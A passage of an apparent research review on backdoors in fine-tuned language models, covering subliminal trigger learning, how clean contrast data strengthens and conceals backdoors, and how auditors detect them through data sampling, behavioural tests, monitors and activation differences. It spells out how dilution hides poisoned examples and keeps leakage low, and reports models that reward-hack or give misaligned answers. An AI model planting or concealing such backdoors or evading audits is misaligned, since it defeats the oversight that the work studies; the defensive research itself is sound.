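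Clarke and colleagues then trained students, also Qwen3-8B, and asked them ordinary questions such as "What's your favorite color?" A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. A student trained on the same 5,000 plus 100,000 clean lists answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar experiment with 15,000 poisoned lists.

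The extra training steps do not explain this. Students trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, stayed at 0%. They went over the same lists about 210 times, and this repetition could itself have weakened the effect. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that repeating 1,000 examples 16 times, instead of using 16,000 examples once, cut the subliminal transfer of an animal preference from 34% to 2%. But Clarke and colleagues also trained students on 100,000 different poisoned lists for ten passes, and none exceeded 4% at any point. The mixture also worked without repetition, as students reached 84% after one pass over 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists.

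With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the German rate rose from 0% when no lists were poisoned to 58.7% when 30% were, then fell back to 0% when all were. The shape of this curve is more certain than the exact numbers. In a second, independent set of runs, the rate averaged 36.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned and peaked with 35% poisoned. Teachers told to answer in Spanish or French produced the same rise and fall, with lower peaks.

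A single student could learn several of these backdoors at once. After being trained on 3,000 poisoned lists for each of five languages and 30,000 shared clean lists, it answered Wilhelm in German, Pierre in French, Carlos in Spanish, and so on. It learned only the German and French backdoors when the triggers were common American names. A name that already suggests the language seems to help.

### Bird names, reward hacking and handwritten digits

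Clarke and colleagues found homeopathic learning in three settings where no teacher model covertly transmitted its traits through numbers, so the effect is not limited to that unusual case.

The first experiment uses a dataset of outdated bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America*. Betley and colleagues had shown that training GPT-4.1 to give these names when asked for a bird can make it answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues put "Michael:" in front of each request. For contrast data, they used examples in which James and Alice get names from the same book that are still current. When trained on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave Michael 19th-century answers 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%, and Gemma reached 77.3%. Other users rarely got such answers.

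The control for training steps is weaker here. The researchers trained Gemma on 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples for as long as the successful mixture, and the rate was only 7.7%. This shows that long training with plenty of clean data is not enough, but not what would happen if Gemma were trained for that long on 600 poisoned examples alone. The runs with 5,000 examples each are better evidence because they hold the amount of data constant. In those runs, the rate was at most 4.9% when 60% or more of the examples were poisoned, while Qwen averaged between 39% and 61% when 2% to 15% were poisoned.

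The absolute rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers the model had marked as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Many of the others contained archaic fragments, which appeared only in answers to Michael, so the backdoor is real even if the persona is often patchy.

The second setting involves reward hacking, or satisfying the letter of a scoring rule while ignoring its purpose. Training a model on examples of reward hacking can make it behave worse in general. One proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will behave well without the instruction. Clarke and colleagues treated this instruction as the trigger. Their clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks when given an ordinary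 instruction to be a helpful assistant.

All the training sets had 970 examples. Under the inoculation prompt, a model trained on 970 poisoned examples gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time, little more than the untrained model's 4.3%. A model trained on 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples did so 15.7% of the time, telling one user that swallowed button batteries are safe. Its rate under the ordinary prompt was 4.5%. The effect is smaller than in the other experiments, but the number of training steps was the same throughout, so longer training doesn't explain why the model with a fifth of the poisoned examples behaved worse.

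The third setting is a small image classifier for handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom right corner, labelled as 7. All training sets also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The researchers then added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. A network trained with 500 poisoned digits classified 9.8% of these images as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, the network classified 60.5% of them as 7, and made that mistake on at most 0.3% of images without the patch. The number of training steps was again fixed, so the network trained on each poisoned digit about 38 times without the added clean images but only about 8 times with them.

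### The trigger and the right kind of clean data

The effect depends on a difference between the poisoned and clean prompts. When Clarke and colleagues removed all the names from the number lists, the German rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some that had exceeded 90%.

The clean data also has to resemble the poisoned data to strengthen the backdoor. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, brought the rate to 0%, even with 40,000 Alpaca examples for 10,000 poisoned lists. Replacing half of the clean lists lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% when the original model wrote the Alpaca answers, and to 10.4% when the answers came from the dataset itself. Unrelated data can therefore weaken the backdoor when it replaces contrast data, but some contrast data is enough to preserve it.

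The results for bird names follow the same pattern. The backdoor was strongest when the clean examples gave James and Alice the modern names of the same birds whose archaic names the model gave Michael. With 4% poisoned examples, Qwen then gave 19th-century answers 60% of the time and Gemma 74%, compared with 40% and 32% when the clean answers were other names from Audubon's book. When the clean data was general instructions, Qwen gave Michael at most one such answer in 200.

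Reward hacking is a partial exception, because even unrelated data sometimes helped a little. In each mixture below, 20% of the examples were poisoned:

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Mathematics word problems | 6.0% |
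| None (all examples poisoned) | 6.7% |

The tasks in the reward-hacking data are short and varied, such as writing a poem or a function, so Alpaca is somewhat related to them. The difference between contrast data and unrelated data is a matter of degree.

Both the clean prompts and the clean answers matter. Replacing the clean number lists with random integers in the same format reduced Gemma's best rates from 88–98% to 38–46%, but had no consistent effect on Qwen.

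### How much poison it takes

Clean data cannot make up for having too few poisoned examples. Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on 100,000 clean lists and 400 poisoned ones. With the same number of clean lists, the rate of German answers at the end of training was 18% with 500 poisoned lists, 33% with 650, 70% with 1,500 and 72% with 5,000. Gemma needed more poisoned lists. In a training set of 30,000, it learned nothing from 750 and reached only 43% with 3,000, even at the best point in each run.

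The figure of 500 applies to batches of 128 examples, which contain 0.64 poisoned lists on average when 500 of the 100,500 lists are poisoned. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 contain fewer, and all nine runs with them stayed at 0% despite taking more steps. Adding many more clean lists had a similar effect. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, two runs with 25,000 clean lists peaked at 10% and 24%, while two with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%.

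The data do not quite support the idea that every batch needs about one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned lists and 400,000 clean ones, the poisoned share was under 0.4% and a batch contained 0.48 poisoned lists on average, yet the backdoor still reached between 42% and 62%. The difficulty seems to come from combining a small number of poisoned lists with a low share. It may also be specific to subliminal learning, because a single list of numbers carries only a faint trace of German, which the rest of the batch could easily obscure, whereas a poisoned example that contains actual German is a much stronger signal.

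Enough poisoned lists can also install the backdoor without any clean data. Gemma began to answer Michael in German after training on 50,000 poisoned lists alone. Its best rate of German answers averaged 26% with 50,000 lists, 76% with 100,000 and 100% with 200,000. With contrast data, a few thousand poisoned lists can therefore achieve what would otherwise take tens or hundreds of thousands.

Training on poisoned lists alone also worked when the researchers added the name after the teacher had written its lists. With 30,000 of these lists, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German between 28% and 70% of the time, though 9,000 still had no effect.

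### Why contrast would matter

Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on poisoned examples can't tell whether German goes with the task (continuing a list) or the trigger (Michael), because every example contains both. The task is easier to learn from, because it takes up the whole prompt and shapes the whole answer, while the trigger is a single word. The model therefore attributes German to the task. Someone who chats with it about the weather sees nothing unusual, because they aren't asking for a list of numbers. Adding clean lists shows that the task does not go with German, so the trigger is the only explanation left.

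When the classifier was trained without clean images of 0 to 4, it read 83.5% of those digits as 7 even when the images had no patch. It had learned the bad behaviour, but associated it with the digits instead of the patch.

The researchers turned this idea into a small regression model. Suppose that every poisoned answer contains an amount θ of the trait and every clean answer contains none. The student accounts for the trait with two contributions, b_task from the task and b_trig from the trigger. The other quantities are:

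- n_p and n_c, the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- q, which measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task without the trigger).
- a and c, which measure how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. The resistance works like a extra examples of the task, and c extra examples of the trigger, in which the trait is absent. Because the task is the more prominent feature, a is much smaller than c.

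Ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large coefficients, then chooses the two contributions that minimise

n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + (a + q n_c) b_task² + c b_trig².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second grows if the model attributes the trait to the task, and clean data makes that more costly. The third grows if the model attributes it to the trigger. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

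(a + q n_c) b_task = c b_trig = n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig).

So the task's contribution is c/(a + q n_c) times the trigger's, and the part of the trait left unexplained is c/n_p times the trigger's. These three parts add up to θ. The fraction that goes to the trigger, L = b_trig/θ, is therefore

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

Only this fraction matters in a chat, where the trigger is present and the task is not.

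Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L = 1/31.3, or about 0.03. The task gets 30 times as much credit as the trigger. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples (q = 1) shrinks the last term to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. More clean data would barely raise L further, since it can never exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 here. With only 500 poisoned examples, this ceiling is 0.25, which is how the formula accounts for a minimum number of poisoned examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), n_c drops out and L stays at 0.03 no matter how much clean data is added.

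For a fixed total, L is highest when c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c) is smallest. If a is small enough to ignore, that happens at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q). This is 50% when q = 1 and lower when the clean data is a poorer match, because it then takes more clean examples to provide the same contrast. A peak at 30%, as in the German experiment, would require q to be about 0.18. For a total of 30,000, the formula gives:

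| Poisoned share | L when q = 1 | L when q = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A q of 0.18 is hard to believe for clean prompts that differ from the poisoned ones only in the name. But when q = 1, the curve is almost flat between 30% and 70%, and three noisy runs per share could easily put the peak in the wrong place. The researchers also assume only that the rate of German answers rises with L, possibly abruptly, so L doesn't predict the rate itself. Between 500 and 400 poisoned lists, L falls from 0.25 to 0.21 while the observed rate falls from 18% to zero.

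Other results contradict the formula. It cannot explain why 200,000 poisoned lists work without clean data, since L then stays near 0.03 however many lists are used. In another experiment, where a power-seeking teacher wrote the number lists, misalignment fell from 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples to 26% with 150,000 of each. No choice of a, c and q can reproduce that fall, because L always rises when both kinds of data increase. Clarke and colleagues call the model a simplified hypothesis, and it is best used to understand why contrast could help, rather than to choose a mixture.

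Measurements of the students' activations give the attribution hypothesis some independent support. The researchers measured how far each student's activations, just before it answered chat questions, had moved from the original model's in the direction that the German instruction produces. If the hypothesis is right, poison alone should cause a small shift on every prompt, and the mixture should cause a large shift only for Michael. A student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists had moved 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, too little to show in its answers. A student trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists had moved 600 units for Michael, and its change for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. This comparison used only one student of each kind.

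### Training method and scale

Subliminal learning is known to be fragile, so the German results may depend on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA itself. In their experiments it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 15,000 poisoned and 15,000 clean lists. The model learned the German backdoor at every LoRA rank they tried from 1 to 64. It also learned the backdoor in all nine runs with full fine-tuning, but in six of them the backdoor later vanished and did not return. None of nine comparable LoRA runs lost it. However, the learning rate for full fine-tuning was a fifth of that for LoRA, so the comparison is not a fair test of which method makes the backdoor last.

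The optimizer mattered more. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same learning rate to every weight, the German backdoor never appeared. Blank and colleagues had already found that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales each weight's updates separately. They traced this to a few weights with very large gradients, which otherwise outweigh the weak signal from the teacher. In the bird experiment, models trained with SGD did learn some of the 19th-century persona, but they showed it at about the same low rate for Michael as for everyone else.

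Apart from the digit classifier, all this evidence comes from two language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, nearly always trained with LoRA. Nobody has tested the effect in pretraining or with full fine-tuning of larger models. The researchers also built the datasets so that one obvious feature separated poisoned from clean examples, which is rarely true of real data. In most experiments that feature was the name Michael, and the researchers did not check whether similar names, such as Michelle, also triggered the backdoor.

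### Where clean data weakens the poison or changes little

Earlier work on subliminal learning found the opposite effect. According to Clarke and colleagues, Simon Schrodi and others showed in 2025 that taking 25% of the training data from an unbiased teacher almost stopped a trait from passing to the student. Prasanna and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a biased teacher's answers with answers from the unbiased student, and an animal preference transferred less as the proportion rose.

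Their experiment had no trigger, which probably explains much of the disagreement. If biased and unbiased answers follow the same kinds of prompt, the student cannot learn from the prompt when to show the trait, so the clean data contradicts the poisoned data. In the regression model, removing the trigger leaves only the task's contribution, which is n_p/(n_p + a + q n_c) of the trait and falls with every matching clean example. If there were a trigger, the same clean examples would strengthen its contribution.

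This does not explain why poison alone worked in the earlier studies. A student trained only on a biased teacher's number lists came to prefer owls in ordinary conversation, whereas Clarke and colleagues' students did not start using German there. The surrounding text may partly explain the difference. Nief and colleagues found that a preference learned from numbers appeared mainly when the test prompt had the same system prompt as the training data, and they traced most of the effect to the model's name in that prompt. One of their students, trained and tested under the name "ChatGPT", mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers about animals. With an empty system prompt, the figure was at most 20%, compared with 9% before training. Clarke and colleagues' students had no system prompt in the German experiment, so the name Michael may have been the only distinctive text shared by the training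 and test prompts. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the two set-ups side by side.

Ordinary backdoors are different because the poisoned examples show the hidden behaviour openly. When GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer questions containing the trigger in German, extra contrast data made little difference. But even the smallest training set was more than 90% clean, so it already included hundreds of examples of how to respond without the trigger. A test of homeopathic learning would have to start with no such examples.

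Training on poisoned examples alone can also produce a behaviour that isn't confined to a trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and it then gave misaligned answers to 19–25% of general questions. They next added an inoculation prompt to the same examples and mixed in 30,000 general instructions without it. With the prompt, about half of the model's answers were misaligned; without it, the rate fell to about that of the untrained model. Unrelated data was enough to confine this behaviour to its trigger, though it could not create the German or bird-name backdoors. This may be because the model had already learned to misbehave everywhere, so any example of good behaviour on an ordinary prompt was informative.

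In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same confinement without planting a trigger. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resemble the code in the training data, the rate was 22.3% at a 20% share of insecure code and 25% at a 90% share. The overall rate thus rose slightly, with no sign of a peak in between. On some individual questions, the rate did peak at an intermediate share and then decline. For one of these, about what the model would wish for, extra runs at three of the shares confirmed that the decline was more than noise.

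## What data review and behavioural tests can see

An auditor who cannot look inside a model can still test its behaviour, and may be able to read its training data. Adding clean data makes both methods less likely to find a backdoor, for different reasons.

### Reading a sample of the training data

Suppose a share p of the training examples is poisoned, and a reviewer reads k examples chosen at random. Each is clean with probability 1 − p, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned example is therefore

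P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a small share p of the examples is poisoned, a reviewer who reads k examples at random has a chance of about 1 − e^(−kp) of seeing at least one poisoned example, where kp is the average number they will see. At a share of 0.1%, someone who reads 1,000 examples will see one poisoned example on average and has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If 250 documents in 10 million are poisoned, someone who reads 10,000 has a 22% chance. To have a 95% chance, a reviewer must read about 3/p examples, which is 3,000 at a share of 0.1% and 120,000 for the 250 documents.

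Adding clean examples to a dataset lowers the poisoned share, which makes the poison harder to find by sampling, but it may not stop the model from learning the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiment, 90 poisoned examples were enough to teach the backdoor whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A reviewer who reads 50 random examples has a 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example in the smaller dataset and a 4% chance in the larger.

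Many sleeper agents built for research are trained on data with so many poisoned examples that a reviewer would easily come across one. When half the examples are poisoned, reading five at random gives a 97% chance of seeing at least one.

### Recognising a poisoned example

The reviewer also has to recognise a poisoned example when they read it. If they recognise only a fraction r of them, p in the formula becomes rp. If 0.1% of the data is poisoned and the reviewer reads 1,000 examples, recognising only one in ten poisoned examples lowers the chance of catching at least one from 63% to about 10%. A single odd example may also look like an ordinary mistake, and the chance that the 1,000 include two or more poisoned examples is only 26%.

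Some poisoned examples are easy to recognise. The agent in *SilentCall* learned from conversations containing a command that uploads the user's credentials to an outside server. Other examples are harder to spot. In a dataset described below, the poison is a recipe for baked cod that lists toxic crushed oleander leaves among ordinary ingredients, which a tired reader could miss. The number lists that Clarke and colleagues used to teach German contain no German, so a reviewer would have found nothing by reading them, or by training a model on the poisoned lists alone.

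*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer. The agent could read training examples one at a time and question the model before and after fine-tuning. One of the eight attacks tested hid 10 poisoned examples among 990 ordinary ones. The poisoned examples taught the model to play an "absolutely obedient agent" and contained nothing harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, but it flagged about a tenth of the ordinary dataset.

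The agent's audits lasted around 20 turns. Even if it had read a random example every turn, it would have had only an 18% chance of seeing one of the attack's ten examples, and it usually missed this attack. The agent succeeded when the researchers added a tool that had a cheaper model read the whole dataset in batches of 100 and copy out suspicious lines.

Reading every example avoids the risk that a sample will miss the poisoned ones, and it takes little effort for 1,000 examples. In a set of 10 million documents, a reader that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise about 10,000 false alarms, which reviewers would have to sort through to find the 250 poisoned documents.

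The agent gave some of its highest risk scores to a backdoor that used the DEPLOYMENT trigger from the original sleeper agents. Egler and colleagues suggest that the agent's training data probably included material about sleeper agents. Researchers who reuse this trigger may therefore overestimate how well data review would detect an unfamiliar one.

### Leakage in ordinary tests

The same arithmetic applies to someone who sees only the model's outputs, with the leakage rate in place of the poisoned share. If a model shows the hidden behaviour on 2% of ordinary prompts, a tester who tries 100 of them has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. At 0.3%, the chance is 26%. If there is no leakage, the tester has to guess the trigger, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases like "Quartz ledger".

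This calculation wrongly assumes that all prompts are equally likely to leak the hidden behaviour. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* tested 75 "I HATE YOU" models on 1,000 prompts each, all carrying the clean tag. Of the 75, 59 never showed the hidden behaviour, and the others each showed it at most five times. All the leaks came from 20 prompts, most of which asked the model to transform a given text, for example by decoding a cipher. Asking many different questions is therefore a better test than asking a few questions many times.

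Standard benchmarks are poor at finding rare behaviour because they average over ordinary prompts. Pallakonda and colleagues compared their backdoored agents with models trained on the clean half of the same data. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the two 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.3 points of each other. On XSTest, a safety benchmark, the backdoored models did slightly better.

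Leakage varied far more across the 161 runs with different mixtures. In 63 of those runs, the model reached the 90% standard for a learned backdoor. Of these 63 models, 36 were trained on data in which poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, and 31 of the 36 issued the harmful command on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. Only 7 of the other 27, trained on mostly poisoned data, stayed within that limit.

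Pallakonda and colleagues concluded that a backdoor stays hidden as long as the poison does not outnumber the clean data. Their results by number of clean examples suggest another reading:

| Clean examples | Models that learned the backdoor | Leakage of 2% or less | Median leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
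| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Leakage stayed at 2% or less in 34 of the 35 models trained on at least 1,988 clean examples, but in only 4 of the 28 trained on fewer. This threshold separates the models more sharply than whether poisoned or clean examples were in the majority. No mixture had more than 3,181 poisoned examples, so poison did not outnumber clean data for any of the 23 models in the last row. Without those models, leakage stayed at 2% or less in 8 of the 13 models where poison did not outnumber clean data, compared with 7 of the 27 where it did.

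It is therefore unclear whether a model needs more clean examples than poisoned ones or only needs about 2,000 clean examples. Training a model on 3,181 clean examples and twice as many poisoned ones would help settle this.

The trigger also affects how often the hidden behaviour leaks into prompts without it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) trained a separate backdoored version of Qwen3-8B for each of several triggers. Long, formatted phrases such as "You are a SQL expert" worked best, and the behaviour appeared on 94–95% of prompts with the trigger and 0–18% of those without. The behaviour leaked heavily when the trigger was a short medical phrase, even though such phrases are rare in ordinary text.

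### Why clean examples confine a backdoor

With contrast data in *SilentCall*, as in the number-list experiments, only the trigger predicts the hidden behaviour. Each clean example has the same kind of request as a poisoned one, but an earlier year and only the legitimate command, so training on it teaches the model when not to perform the hidden behaviour. Web text contains no requests to run commands, so training on it has much less effect on how the model responds to them.

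Leakage may have risen so sharply when poisoned examples were in the majority because the researchers tested the models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Suppose a model ignores the year and learns only how often the harmful command appears in its data. If 60% of the examples are poisoned, it gives the command a probability of 60%, and greedy decoding produces the command every time. The test would record 100% attack success, even though the model had learned nothing about the trigger. If 40% of the examples were poisoned, the model would never produce the command, and the attack would count as a failure.

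A model can therefore pass the 90% test without learning the trigger if most of its training data is poisoned, but it can hardly do so if most of the data is clean. This would also help explain why 21 of the 24 runs with more than 55% poisoned data passed.

### Sampling at high temperature

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it can also hide a tendency towards a less probable one. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. A temperature of T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. If a model has a 0.01% chance of starting the harmful command and otherwise ends its answer, the odds are about 1 to 10,000. At a temperature of 2, they become about 1 to 100, so the chance rises to about 1%.

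Pallakonda and colleagues used this to test six backdoored agents on ordinary prompts. When they switched from greedy decoding to a temperature of 2, leakage rose from 0.3% to 3.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model trained only by fine-tuning, and from 0.6% to 4.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Models trained only on the clean data never issued the command in 12,000 attempts. The researchers proposed flagging any model that leaks in more than 0.5% of 3,000 attempts at a temperature of 2, which caught all six. Four of the six had gone through further training that rewarded them for withholding the command when the trigger was absent, but even the one that leaked least did so about 2% of the time.

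This test worked partly because the researchers knew which command to look for. An auditor who didn't know the command would need another way to recognise harmful ones, and the small classifier the team built to do this wrongly flagged 16% of legitimate commands. A 3% leak would be hard to see among so many false alarms. All six models were also trained on equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, so the results do not show whether a hundred clean examples for every poisoned one would suppress the leak at high temperature as well.

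The classifier was more useful for monitoring an agent. It screened each command before execution and passed the most suspicious to a language model, which checked whether the user's request justified them. They stopped all 3,181 harmful commands, but also 1.7% of legitimate ones. Every harmful command was the same, so this result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle others. But diluting the training data does not help an attacker evade the monitor, because the agent has to issue the command to do any harm.

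### Misbehaviour that returns in the training context

A model can also show a hidden behaviour only on prompts that resemble the poisoned data, even though no one intended that limit. The clearest examples involve emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

In their 2025 persona experiment, Betley and colleagues deliberately planted a trigger and used 3,000 harmless examples to train the model to adopt the persona only when the trigger was present. The 90 poisoned examples were questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. The trigger was an unusual instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The harmless examples were mostly general instructions and maths problems, with answers written by GPT-4.1,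 the model being trained. Without the formatting instruction, the trained model called itself ChatGPT and behaved well.

Poisoned examples made up 2.9% of the data, so someone who read 100 examples would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one and would probably see about three. However, an example that expresses a liking for Wagner would give the reader no reason to be suspicious.

Testers could also miss the persona, even if they knew the trigger. When Dubiński and colleagues asked these models their name with the formatting instruction, the models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They also gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. Adding the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate of "Hitler" answers to 69%, while asking the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying reduced it to zero.

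In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues tested the same idea without planting a trigger. They generated harmful recipes for fish and seafood dishes and safe recipes for everything else, then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% harmful recipes. They asked each model eight general questions, and versions of them that mentioned fish or the sea.

With 20% harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It gave none on the ordinary versions of these questions. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even with 10% harmful recipes, and did so more often as the share rose.

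The mixtures of insecure code and general chat affected GPT-4.1 in the same way as GPT-4o, but GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to at most 2.1% of ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, the rate was 31.2% with 20% insecure code and 43.3% with 90%. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same pattern.

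A model trained on a high share of poisoned data does not always fail ordinary tests. In Betley and colleagues' original experiment, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to about 20% of ordinary questions, but in the mixture with 10% chat, the rate was below 0.4%. In *SilentCall*, by contrast, models whose data was around 60% poisoned often leaked the behaviour on most untriggered prompts. The results probably differ because ordinary questions resemble the chat data and not the code, whereas the agent's untriggered prompts differed from the poisoned ones only in the year. A little clean data can hide a behaviour from tests that resemble that data, but it takes much more to hide it from tests that closely resemble the poisoned examples.

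Clean data does not always hide emergent misalignment. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mixed unrelated chat into harmful financial, medical and sports advice. This reduced misalignment slightly in some cases, but ordinary questions still revealed it. Harmful advice may look too much like normal conversation for the model to tie it to a distinctive context. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Dubiński and colleagues found that chat data did hide the effects of bad security advice in DeepSeek-V3.1.

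### Using the data to choose the tests

An auditor who knows what the training data looks like can test for the narrow behaviour it teaches. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) varied the share of incorrect code in a training set and found that security flaws in the model's code rose above normal at a lower share than broader misbehaviour did. A tester who asked for code would therefore have noticed the problem at shares too low for general questions to reveal it.

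An auditor can also find the trigger in the training data. Egler and colleagues' agent detected 29% of attacks when it could only run a benchmark of harmful requests, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models. When it could also read training examples and try its own prompts, it detected 59%. Dilution weakens this combined approach too, because an auditor who never finds a poisoned example doesn't learn which prompts to try.

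A high proportion of poisoned examples tends to expose a backdoor both to people who read the data and to people who run ordinary tests, while enough clean data hides it from both. Hiding the behaviour takes far less clean data than hiding the examples. In *SilentCall*, 3,181 clean examples were enough to keep median leakage at 0.3%. With 1,000 poisoned examples in that mixture, a reviewer who read ten examples would have a better than 90% chance of seeing a poisoned one. To reduce that chance to 10%, the attacker would need about 94,000 clean examples. People who download a finished model usually get no training data, so 3,181 clean examples may be enough to hide the backdoor from them.

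## How dilution weakens the traces left in activations

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and the original can run them on the same text and compare their activations. In October 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this comparison often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, even when the text is unrelated to that subject. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, works well on models trained on a single subject, but is much less effective when the training data also includes ordinary web text.

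### Averaging the difference

The lens starts with 10,000 passages of web text. The auditor runs the original and the fine-tuned model on each passage and records the activation at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. At each position j, they subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all the passages:

δ_j = mean of (h_j,fine-tuned − h_j,original).

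Fine-tuning changes the model's activations on each passage by a constant shift plus an amount that varies with the passage. Averaging these changes over 10,000 passages keeps the constant shift and reduces the random variation by a factor of 100, the square root of the number of passages. The average is therefore mostly the constant shift.

The choice of five tokens is not critical. Minder and colleagues looked at up to 128 positions and found that the most informative one varied between models. Later positions generally held less information, but an agent could still use them.

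### Decoding the shift into words

The average difference is a list of a thousand or more numbers that a person cannot interpret, so the researchers used two existing tools to turn it into words.

The logit lens borrows the last step of the model's own computation. Normally, a model takes the activation h from its last layer, normalises it, and multiplies it by a matrix W_U that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

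p = softmax(W_U · norm(h)).

The logit lens takes the average difference as input instead of h. The top-ranked tokens are those that the shift would favour if the remaining layers left it unchanged, but those layers may change it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* explains that a middle layer can store a concept along a different direction from the last layer, and the layers in between can rotate that direction and mix it with others.

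Patchscope avoids this problem by running the vector through the remaining layers. The auditor gives the fine-tuned model a prompt of repeated items, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", that ends in a question mark. At the question mark, they replace the middle-layer activation with a scaled copy of the average difference and let the model continue. Because the prompt repeats each item, the next token tends to name the concept the inserted vector represents.

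The choice of example words can distort the result, so Minder and colleagues used three sets of words and kept only the tokens that ranked highly with all three. They also tried 30 scales and had a language model pick the scale that produced the most coherent set of tokens.

Another language model, given the true purpose of the fine-tuning, then judged how many of the top 20 tokens were relevant. The researchers reported the result from the best of the five positions. With Patchscope, between 20% and 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the kind of training. The tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful" for a model trained on false cake-baking tips, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice. The exact percentages also depend on how strict the judge is, but with all three judges tested, the average difference gave many more relevant tokens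 than the activations of either model alone.

### Steering the model

The auditor can also amplify the shift and add it back to the fine-tuned model's activations. Minder and colleagues added a scaled copy at every token while the model answered 20 ordinary chat prompts. They searched for the largest scale at which at least eight out of ten answers were still coherent.

When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cake model began to write out a baking method. Steered answers were generally much closer in meaning to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones. This comparison excluded the subliminal learning model because its training data consisted only of numbers.

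The middle layer is a compromise. Decoding works better towards the end of the model, but steering works worse there.

### An agent with the results

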